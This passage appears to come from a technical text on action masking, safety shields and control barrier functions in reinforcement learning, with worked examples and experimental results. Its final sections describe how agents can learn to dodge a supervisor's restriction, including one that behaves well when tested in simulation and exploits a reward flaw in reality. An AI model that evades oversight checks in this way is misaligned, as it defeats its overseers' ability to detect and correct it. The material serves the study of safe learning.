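| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The gap is mainly due to exploration. The agent usually has two units to command, so a random choice of square is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% of the time on the largest. The masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the largest map, the penalised agents needed between 7,000 and 9,600 steps.

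The penalties also led agents to learn how to avoid penalties before they learned the task, as happened with the robot arm that learned to keep still. An untrained agent on the largest map that loses 1 point per invalid action can expect to lose about 199 points in a 200-step game, far more than it could earn by harvesting. With penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, agents on that map had almost stopped selecting invalid units by the end of training, but they still harvested next to nothing. With no penalty, about 198 selections per game were still invalid.

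Half a million steps is a short training run, and unmasked agents can do much better with more training. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their strongest network design scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one, so in this case the mask mainly saved training time.

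Their paper also explains why unmasked training starts so slowly. Suppose an agent has to walk down a long corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". At every step along the corridor "descend" is useless, so training lowers its score. The same network weights produce the scores at the staircase, so the score falls there too, before the agent has ever reached it. If $K_T$ is the accumulated downward push after $T$ updates and $n$ is the number of actions, the probability of choosing "descend" at the staircase is at most

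$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

With 43 actions, the probability of choosing "descend" starts at about 0.023, and lowering its logit by 5.5 brings it below 0.0001. Zabounidis and colleagues measured a fall of that size within 50 million steps in Craftax. The probability then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. A bonus for varied behaviour keeps the probability above a minimum but makes learning less efficient. A mask prevents the problem because "descend" gets no gradient in states where it is forbidden.

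### What happens when the mask comes off

Huang and Ontañón also tested agents without the mask they had trained with. Returns fell on every map, and the agents went back to selecting invalid units.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Invalid units selected per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

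These agents still harvested far more than the penalised agents on the three larger maps. They had learned what to do with a valid unit, but not which squares to avoid.

The four-action example shows why. Suppose training with the mask on keeps reinforcing $a_0$ until the scores are 3, 0, 1 and 0. The forbidden action $a_2$ still has its original score of 1, while the other permitted actions, $a_1$ and $a_3$, have dropped to 0. With the mask, the agent picks $a_0$ 91% of the time and never picks $a_2$. Without it, the agent picks $a_2$ 11% of the time, more often than $a_1$ or $a_3$, even though it never tried $a_2$ during training.

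In a real network, updates in other states can also change the forbidden action's score, so the effect of removing the mask is hard to predict. It was much worse in Craftax than in μRTS. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask in Craftax, the average score of their strongest agents fell from 45.6 to −0.9, which means that the agents lost health and achieved almost nothing. Some of these games may have ended when the agent stepped into lava, which the masks had blocked.

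In these experiments, then, the mask rather than the policy provided most of the protection. Tests with the mask on can't show what the agent would do without it, because the mask blocks forbidden actions however highly the network scores them.

If the true mask is unavailable after training, the network can predict it instead. Zabounidis and colleagues added outputs that estimate whether each action is valid, and trained them on the true masks. After training, the agent used its own predictions as the mask and scored 43.2. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough in a game where most invalid actions do nothing. If a forbidden action could injure someone, a mask with that error rate would be a much weaker safeguard than the true one.

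Another is to train the policy itself to avoid masked actions. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, describe two ways of treating these actions in a simulated factory, where an agent decides which job to process next. The standard treatment gives them no gradient. The other adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

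$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda_{\text{inv}} \sum_{a \text{ invalid}} \pi(a \mid s)$$

The term has an effect only if $\pi$ is the network's probability before masking, because the probability after masking is already zero. In the four-action example with $\lambda_{\text{inv}} = 1$, it pushes the score of $a_2$ down by 0.19 and the other three up by 0.06 each. The push weakens as the probability of $a_2$ shrinks, so the forbidden action becomes rare but not impossible. The agent doesn't have to try the action before this penalty takes effect, as it would with an ordinary penalty.

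Lassoued and colleagues use the two treatments for different kinds of restriction. A machine breakdown is a temporary outside event, so the agent gains nothing by learning to avoid that machine, and a mask with no gradient is enough. The order of steps within a job is a permanent rule, so it makes sense for the policy to learn it. In their experiment on masks, the masked agent learned more steadily than the unmasked one and ended with a higher reward. They didn't test there whether the extra loss term would keep an agent within the rules once the mask is gone.

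Huang and Ontañón tried a cruder form of masking, in which the agent samples from the masked probabilities but trains on the unmasked gradient. Its returns were mostly as good as with a proper mask, and better on the smallest map, at 59.6 points. But the policy changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map the agents took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% with a proper mask.

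### Impossible moves and unsafe moves

Most of the masks in these experiments block moves that the game would reject anyway, whereas a safety mask has to block moves that are possible and may even earn reward. The two kinds look the same in code, but designing them requires different knowledge, and mistakes in them have different consequences.

In *Learning to Recharge*, Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of masking and penalties in a simulation of a drone that must survey an area and return to recharge. They trained three agents at each of four levels of masking, for 120 million steps. Any violation, such as entering a no-fly zone or running out of battery in the air, brought a 5-point penalty and ended the flight.

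| Mask | What it forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Two agents never took off, and the third flew out and didn't return |
| Valid | Impossible actions, such as taking off while in the air | No surveys completed, 10–20% of flights crashed |
| Immediate | Also any move into a no-fly zone | 90–95% of surveys completed, the rest crashed |
| Invariant | Also any move that leaves too little battery to reach a landing zone | Learned the task early, no crashes |

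Blocking impossible actions did not make the drone safe or competent. Blocking immediate violations still let it fly into places it couldn't get back from. The strictest mask lets the drone enter a square only if it can still reach a landing zone and land before the battery runs out. With 10 steps of battery left, for example, it must be able to land within 9 steps of entering the square. Every permitted move therefore leaves at least one permitted move after it, so a drone that starts in a safe position stays safe. The proof relies on an accurate map, a known battery level and movements that always succeed. The simulation meets these conditions, but a real flight in wind might not.

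The same experiment shows how a penalty can stop working when designers change another training setting. The drone lost 0.02 points at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties for flying forever add up to only 2 points, so it is never worth taking the 5-point crash penalty to avoid them. With a discount factor of 0.999, they add up to 20 points. When Theile and colleagues raised the discount factor during training, crashing became the best option for agents that couldn't yet complete the survey reliably, so they had to keep it at 0.99 for the comparison. The strictest mask avoided this problem because it ruled out crashes whatever the reward.

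A missing entry in a mask for impossible moves makes the agent waste a turn, but a missing entry in a safety mask lets it do the damage that the mask was there to prevent. An extra entry in either mask removes a legitimate option, and the agent can't discover the mistake because it never tries the action.

A safety mask can also forbid every action. If every score becomes −100 million, the softmax gives all the actions the same probability, so the agent picks one at random. The software needs an explicit rule for this case. When no action is permitted, the shielding tool by Pranger and Könighofer, which gives the agent a mask at each step, allows only the actions with the lowest risk. This is a sensible fallback, but the chosen action may still exceed the user's risk limit.

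### Who has to know the list

The rules of the game or simulator usually already determine which moves are impossible, but somebody still has to turn those rules into a mask. Zabounidis and colleagues wrote their masks by hand to match the game's code. In Craftax, for example, "descend" is valid only if the player is standing on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor.

Masking unsafe moves requires knowing what each action leads to. Pranger and Könighofer calculate the mask automatically, but the user has to supply a model of the environment, a definition of "unsafe", a risk limit, and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. An error in any of these can produce a wrong mask, even if the calculation is correct.

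Designers sometimes go further and mask actions they merely consider unwise. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) allow only actions close to what a human rule of thumb suggests. If the rule says to order 100 items and the permitted margin is 20, the agent can order between 80 and 120. These masks considerably improved the scheduling of cars in a paint shop. When agents had to manage electricity load by switching off equipment a limited number of times, they learned to do so only with a mask. But masks that were too restrictive made results worse. An agent that may order at most 120 items can't learn to order more when demand jumps to 200.

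Sometimes people know the rules but the agent can't easily tell when they apply. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) gave an agent the rules of Sudoku but showed it the board only as an image. The agent learned to read the digits using feedback on whether each move broke a rule, and it built the mask from its current reading. On a 5×5 board, 2.5% of its games contained a violation, compared with 100% for an agent that used the adaptive penalty weight from constrained optimisation. Most of the violations came early in training, before the agent could read the board reliably. The masked agent had an advantage in this comparison, because the penalised agent didn't have the rules and had to infer them from its mistakes. The comparison still shows the value of having the rules, since after a single forbidden move the penalised agent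 avoided only that move, while the masked agent also avoided three related ones.

If nobody has the list, the agent can learn it only by trying forbidden actions. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study this case, which can arise in engineering design when checking whether a change is permissible takes an expensive simulation. In their model, an invalid action ends the episode. They prove that, in the worst case, any learning method loses at least

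$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\, d-1\}$$

points on average compared with an agent that knows the mask. Here $H$ is the length of an episode, with at most 1 point per step, $T$ is the number of episodes, and $d$ is roughly the number of separate facts the agent has to learn about the mask. With 20-step episodes, 101 such facts and at least 100 episodes, the loss is at least 500 points, or the full reward of 25 episodes.

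Reboul and colleagues consider penalties a poor way to learn a mask. In their setting, one attempt shows conclusively whether an action is valid, so there is no reason to repeat a known violation. With a penalty, the agent treats that result like any other noisy reward and may need many more violations to learn from it. They suggest planning where to experiment. In one of their examples, the agent can test doubtful actions either at the start of an episode, where a mistake loses the whole reward, or near the end, where it loses only a point or two. Planning reduces the lost reward, but the agent still has to carry out some forbidden actions, so the method suits a simulator better than a machine that could hurt someone on the first attempt.

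## Checking a machine's actions before they are carried out

A machine whose first mistake could hurt someone needs a checker that tests each action before the motors carry it out. The checker has to predict what an action will lead to, and it often can't test every option, because many machines have a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to brake.

### The safe action set

Krasowski and colleagues describe the checker as a *safety function*, which takes a state and an action and returns 1 or 0:

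$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is verified safe in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The *safe action set* in a state contains all the actions that pass:

$$\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a \mid \varphi(s,a) = 1\}$$

The checker can reject a harmless action, but it must never accept a dangerous one. It therefore works out every state that the machine might reach after the action, including the effects of the strongest gust or the largest error that its model allows for. Calculating these states exactly is often too slow, so the checker uses a slightly larger range of states, which usually excludes some safe actions from the safe action set.

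An action passes only if every state $s'$ that it could lead to meets two conditions:

$$s' \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s') \neq \emptyset$$

The new state must be safe, for example free of collisions, and at least one further action from it must pass the check.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the machine starts in a safe state with at least one verified action, and takes such an action. The next state is also safe and offers another verified action, so the machine can repeat this until the run ends. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it covers an untrained agent that acts at random as well as a skilled one searching for more reward.

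Since the definition refers to itself, engineers need somewhere to start. They can calculate in advance a set of states that the machine can always stay inside, and accept an action only if it leads back into that set. Or the checker can look several steps ahead and accept an action only if some safe sequence of later actions ends in such a set. The strictest mask in Theile and colleagues' drone simulation applied the same reasoning to the risk of running out of battery. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) allows only commands that are safe for the next step and also keep the aircraft within a feasible set.

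### Why a safe next state is not enough

A car near a wall shows what the condition about further actions adds. Suppose the car is 10.5 metres from the wall, driving towards it at 10 m/s, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its maximum deceleration, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The checker runs every tenth of a second.

| Action for the next 0.1 s | Distance left | New speed | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
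|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 9.48 m | 10.5 m/s | 11.03 m | Reject |
| Hold speed | 9.50 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m | Reject |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 9.52 m | 9.7 m/s | 9.41 m | Accept |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.53 m | 9.5 m/s | 9.03 m | Accept |

None of these four actions would make the car hit the wall within the next tenth of a second, so a checker that tested only the next state would accept them all. If the car held its speed, that checker would first reject an action half a metre from the wall. This would be too late to avoid a collision, because even under full braking the car would travel almost a metre in the next tenth of a second. With the proper check, the safe action set at 10.5 metres is braking at about 2.5 m/s² or harder.

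In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) simulated robots crossing a 10-metre square containing ten round obstacles. When the robots had limited acceleration, a simple check that looked two steps (0.02 seconds) ahead let them collide in 87 to 93% of trials, depending on their speed limit. An equally simple check prevented all collisions for robots that could stop instantly. Kim warns that many published safety demonstrations use robots that can stop instantly, or arms modelled in the same way, and so provide little evidence about machines with momentum.

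*Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) gives a definition in which a shield steps in only when the next state would fall outside a set of safe states. This works for the car if the designers have removed from the set every combination of position and speed from which it can't stop in time. If the set includes every state in which the car isn't touching the wall, the shield steps in too late to prevent a collision.

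### Replacement, projection and masking

Once the checker can identify safe actions, designers have to decide what happens when the agent wants to do something else. Replacement executes the agent's action $a$ if it passes and a substitute $\psi(s)$ if it doesn't:

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The substitute action can come from a failsafe controller, which in the car would brake fully, or be chosen at random from the safe actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes recovery policies, which learn to take over when the main policy is likely to reach an unsafe state. A learned recovery policy provides a hard guarantee only if a checker verifies its actions too.

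Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent wanted:

$$a^{\varphi} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \; \text{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$$

Masking a continuous range takes more than deleting options from a list. Krasowski and colleagues' version shrinks the agent's full range onto the safe one:

$$a^{\varphi} = \min \mathcal{A}_\varphi + (a - \min \mathcal{A})\,\frac{\max \mathcal{A}_\varphi - \min \mathcal{A}_\varphi}{\max \mathcal{A} - \min \mathcal{A}}$$

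Suppose the car's agent can output any acceleration from −5 to +5 m/s², and the safe range is −5 to −2.5.

| Agent's output | Failsafe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | −5 | −2.5 | −3.75 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | −4.5 |

These corrections affect what the agent explores. An untrained agent that chooses evenly from the full range picks an unsafe acceleration three quarters of the time. Projection turns all of those choices into −2.5, so the agent gathers most of its experience at the edge of the safe range. Failsafe replacement concentrates its experience on full braking instead. Random replacement spreads the unsafe choices evenly over the safe range, which helps exploration but makes it harder for the agent to use what it has already learned. Masking keeps the agent's own pattern of exploration but compresses it into the safe range, which also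 changes actions that were already safe, such as −3 in the table.

Projection has a further drawback, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call *action aliasing*. Outputs of +5 and 0 both become −2.5, so they have the same consequences and earn the same reward. Training therefore has no reason to move the agent from +5 towards 0, although 0 is much closer to being safe. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

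$$h = w\,\lVert a - a^{\varphi} \rVert^2$$

With $w = 0.1$, the penalty is about 5.6 points for an output of +5 and about 0.6 for an output of 0, so the agent has an incentive to move in the right direction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with this kind of penalty often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none. Later experiments on real quadrotors confirmed this pattern.

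Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to include the projection in training. One treats it as part of the environment, so the agent has to learn its effect from experience. The other builds it into the policy as a final layer and calculates gradients through it. They prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy, because the gradient in the direction of the correction then becomes zero. With a suitable remedy, that design matched or beat the other in a range of environments.

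Some recent work uses continuous masks to help learning rather than to guarantee safety. In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model suggests a range of sensible actions for each state. Training applies the range only some of the time, so that the agent doesn't depend on poor suggestions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a mask that removes combinations of steering and throttle that the vehicle can't physically carry out. Neither mask checks that a safe action will still exist afterwards.

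### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often write the safety condition as a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ that measures the remaining safety margin: positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every action has to satisfy:

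$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

One of their examples is adaptive cruise control, with the margin

$$h = D - \tau v$$

where $D$ is the distance to the car in front, $v$ is the follower's speed and $\tau$ is the minimum time gap. Suppose $\tau$ is 2 seconds, the follower is travelling at 20 m/s and the car in front at a steady 15 m/s. If designers choose $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, then at a distance of 60 metres the margin is 20 metres and may shrink by 10 metres per second, which lets the follower accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 50 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 44 metres it has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 metres, where the margin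 is zero, at 2.5 m/s² or harder.

A filter can then replace any unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. For a large class of machines, the inequality is linear in the command, so a computer can find this replacement quickly. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly outside the safe set, enforcing the same inequality drives it back.

The difficult part is finding $h$. Ames and colleagues describe a method that starts from an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and sets $h$ to the smallest margin the machine would have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the car near the wall, this gives

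$$h = p - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $p$ is the distance to the wall, so $h$ is the distance that would remain once the car had stopped. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, which means that at least one available action always satisfies the inequality.

A designer who sets $h$ equal to the distance from the wall gets no such assurance. Kim calls such a function a *candidate* until someone shows that the machine's actual motors and brakes can satisfy the condition everywhere in the claimed safe set. A steep $\alpha$ allows a fast approach and may then require more braking than the machine can provide, while a shallow one slows the machine down far from any obstacle. In Kim's simulations, the robots with limited acceleration had no collisions at the two most cautious settings, but at the most aggressive one they collided in 50 to 82% of trials. Kim points out that the absence of collisions doesn't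 prove that the cautious settings are valid, since a collision could still occur in an untested situation.

Kim also compared a barrier function used as a penalty with one used as a filter, in a simulation where a robot moves through a crowd. With 20 moving obstacles and 500 test runs per setup, an ordinary agent collided in 19.4% of runs. Adding a training penalty for breaking the barrier condition reduced this to 15.6%, filtering the ordinary agent's actions reduced it to 10.8%, and using both reduced it to 9.8%. Kim says collisions still occurred with the filter because the limits for several obstacles can conflict, leaving no command that satisfies all of them, and because the robot moves for a tenth of a second between checks.

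### A benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of correction on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane and has to hold its position against random disturbances. They trained agents with the standard algorithms TD3, SAC, DQN and PPO, using PPO with both discrete and continuous actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds, and all the checkers for a task used the same precalculated safe set.

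The unprotected agents still broke the safety limits after training had converged, whereas the protected agents never did. In a final test of 30 quadrotor episodes, the three unprotected setups with continuous actions had violation rates of 94 to 96%. Unprotected PPO with discrete actions had no violations, so the need for a checker varied considerably between setups. However, nothing in that agent's training guaranteed that it would stay within the limits.

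Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward on average, although masking did about as well with TD3. Replacement also intervened far less often than projection. With SAC on the quadrotor, for example, the checker changed about 5% of actions under replacement and 52% under projection. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection can trap an agent near the edge of the safe set. After a few corrections in a row, very few safe actions remain, and small numerical errors can make the projection problem unsolvable. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a similar model.

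The quadrotor task also suits a checker. Its target position is a safe state, so the actions that keep the quadrotor safe mostly increase its reward too. A delivery robot that could save time by passing close to pedestrians would probably lose more reward under the same kind of checker.

### What the agent learns from a correction

When the checker changes an action, programmers have to decide what to record for the training algorithm. Suppose the agent outputs an acceleration of 0, but the checker makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s² instead. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording this step.

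| Training record | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0, as the agent proposed | The reward the car received |
| Adaption penalty | 0, as the agent proposed | The reward the car received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | −2.5, as the car carried out | The reward the car received |
| Both | One record of each of the two previous kinds | As in those records |

The adaption penalty produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions, under both replacement and projection. Agents trained with it even outperformed the average unprotected agent. A constant penalty was enough in these tasks, although Krasowski and colleagues caution that other tasks may need careful tuning and that an agent could find ways to exploit the penalty.

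Recording the safe action improved training with projection but worsened training with replacement, although it seems the most accurate choice because it pairs the reward with the action that earned it. The harm was clearest with PPO, which assumes that all its training data come from the current policy. On the quadrotor, agents trained using continuous PPO and random replacement needed corrections on 86% of steps after learning from safe actions, compared with 10% after learning with the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that the critic, the network that estimates future reward, should learn from the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues' results suggest recording safe actions only for algorithms that can learn from data their current policy didn't generate.

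Algorithms that estimate the value of future actions should also exclude any action that the checker would block in the next state. Otherwise, they may give a state a high value because of an action that the machine can never take there. The hypersonic flight controller includes this restriction for that reason.

### What the guarantee depends on

The induction proof depends on the accuracy of the checker's model. If the car's brakes manage 2 m/s² on ice instead of 5, it needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and a checker that assumes 10 metres can approve an action that leads to a crash. The proof also depends on sensors measuring the car's position and speed to within a stated error, so engineers have to verify the perception system as well.

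Making the model more pessimistic also rules out safe actions. If a checker always assumes the road is icy, the car starts slowing 25 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry road. Krasowski and colleagues note that enough caution of this kind would leave a self-driving car standing at the side of the road forever. Restricting the shape of the safe set can also exclude good actions. Krasowski and colleagues' continuous mask requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, which would rule out the car's range of −5 to −2.5. Stolz and colleagues' *Excluding the Irrelevant* later extended continuous masking to more flexible shapes.

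Another driver can hit even a parked car, so no amount of caution can rule out every collision. Engineers therefore often settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that the machine won't cause a collision by breaking the traffic rules. A checker may also find no verified action if an event falls outside its assumptions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a lane-changing agent that switches to adaptive cruise control when this happens.

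Computation limits which machines engineers can protect this way. Replacing an unsafe action with one from a failsafe controller takes little computation because the checker needs only one known safe action. A discrete mask needs one check per option. Calculating the safe set is harder. If a program divides each state variable into 10 values, a machine with 4 variables has 10,000 states to examine, while one with 14 has 100 trillion. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, one of the most general methods, becomes impractical beyond about four state variables. The planar quadrotor has six, so they could protect it only by using a method that represents the safe set more compactly.

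### Protecting robot arms with sampled safe regions

A robot arm with seven joints has far too many possible states for methods that examine every one. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating a small safe region around the arm's current position before each move, and by providing a probabilistic guarantee instead of a hard one.

The method starts with a box containing all the joint positions the arm could reach in one move. It draws 1,024 random positions from the box, plus a few around the intended path, and uses a physics simulator to test each for collisions. If too many collide, the method cuts away the parts of the box that contain them and samples again, for up to 12 rounds. The result is a flat-sided region called a polytope. The mask then shortens the agent's move when needed, so that the arm goes in the intended direction but stays inside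 the polytope.

If $P$ is the polytope and $C$ is the set of positions that are really free of collisions, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\frac{\text{vol}(P \setminus C)}{\text{vol}(P)} > \varepsilon\right] \le \delta$$

With the settings that Beaudin and colleagues used, there is at most a 0.5% chance ($\delta$) that more than 2% of the polytope's volume is unsafe. Over $n$ moves, the chance that this happens at least once is at most $n\delta$, or 4% for eight moves.

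This guarantee applies to the region, and it extends to collisions only if we assume the arm is equally likely to move to any point in the region. A trained agent chooses some moves more often than others, and those moves could fall disproportionately in the unsafe 2%. The extra samples around the intended path reduce this risk, and in the experiments collisions were much rarer than 2%.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a can from a cluttered bin and drop it into another. They compared the method with RAIL, an earlier one that uses a simplified model of the arm.

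| Setup (200 simulated runs) | Tasks completed | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

X-Safe lowered task success by about 7 percentage points, roughly a third of the drop with RAIL. It intervened more often, on 54% of time steps compared with 22.5% for RAIL, but most of its interventions just slow the arm as it approaches an obstacle.

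On about 4% of steps, X-Safe couldn't verify a region in time, so it moved the arm towards the centre of the best region it had found. When the researchers made the arm stop instead, task success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

They then placed an obstacle in the path of a real arm whose agent had trained without one. Without X-Safe, the arm completed the task in 52% of 25 runs and hit something in every run. With X-Safe, it completed the task in 44% of 25 runs and hit nothing. It also hit nothing in 20 more runs in which a camera estimated the obstacle's position. The samples are small. The difference between 52% and 44% is two runs, and 45 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of about 6%.

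The protected arm was slower, averaging 97 seconds per successful run compared with 54. It failed mostly when the agent and the fallback controller pushed in nearly opposite directions, which made the arm loop repeatedly towards the obstacle and away. Beaudin and colleagues expect that training the agent with the mask in place would reduce such losses, but they haven't tested this yet. Their method also assumes that obstacles stay still while the arm moves, so it doesn't yet cover a person reaching into the bin.

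## How training responds to a restriction

An agent that trains behind a checker may learn to act as if the checker weren't there, to rely on it for safety, or to find situations in which it doesn't intervene. Which of these it learns depends largely on what the training algorithm optimises and on whether the software records the agent's original action or the checker's replacement.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

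Langlois and Everitt study this question with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one function to the standard model, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which is the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. An action mask is a simple case. The function can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation first, or who inspects the network's internal activations before letting the agent proceed. It also covers damaged motors that carry out the wrong movement.

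If a restriction costs the agent reward, training can favour two ways of avoiding it:

- An **adversarial state incentive** favours steering towards states where the restriction binds less. If the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner stops it whenever it approaches the stairs, the vacuum could go there while the owner is out.
- An **adversarial policy incentive** favours actions, or whole policies, that don't trigger the restriction. If a cut-off near the stairs responds to speeds above 30 cm/s, the vacuum could approach at 29.

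An algorithm can have either incentive only if a different restriction would lead it to learn a different policy.

The incentives that a restriction creates during training can be harmless or even useful. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The incentives become dangerous when an agent can satisfy the check without behaving safely.

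### Which objectives take account of the restriction

In an ordinary decision process, the common objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that they can lead to different best policies when the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose.

The most direct objective is to maximise the total reward the agent actually receives. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and moving towards those that score best. The scores reflect every effect of the restriction, so this objective creates both incentives.

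Q-learning instead estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. The estimates should satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

The maximum is taken over every action, including those the restriction would block, and $P_A$ doesn't appear. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without the restriction, and Q-learning creates neither incentive.

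Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Under a restriction, the next action $a'$ in Sarsa's update could be either the one the policy chooses or the one the agent carries out. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa and the second Empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa accounts for restrictions on later steps, but it compares the current options as if each would be carried out unchanged.

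| Objective | Example | Steers towards less restricted states | Avoids triggering the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, chosen next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Empirical Sarsa's objective may also have no solution. In one counterexample, a supervisor overrides an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. The override makes the action look bad, so the policy should move away from it. But then the supervisor stops intervening, and the action looks best again.

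These results correct an explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to *off-policy* learning. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Virtual Sarsa is *on-policy*, but it ignores restrictions as Q-learning does.

Small changes to an algorithm can make the agent take the restriction into account. For example, the hypersonic flight controller's training excludes blocked actions when estimating the value of the next state. In Q-learning, the same change would take the maximum over permitted actions only, so the agent would plan around the restriction and have a reason to avoid states where it applies.

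### Experiments with a supervisor and an off switch

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment where the agent first chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality. It ends up in the other setting 10% of the time. In either setting it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

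Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of the same algorithm produced the same policy. The last column below follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other setting.

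| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well under test and exploits the flaw in the reward outside the test. It had no description of the supervisor and found this policy because policies of this kind scored higher, although it needed far more training data to do so. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their constant failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

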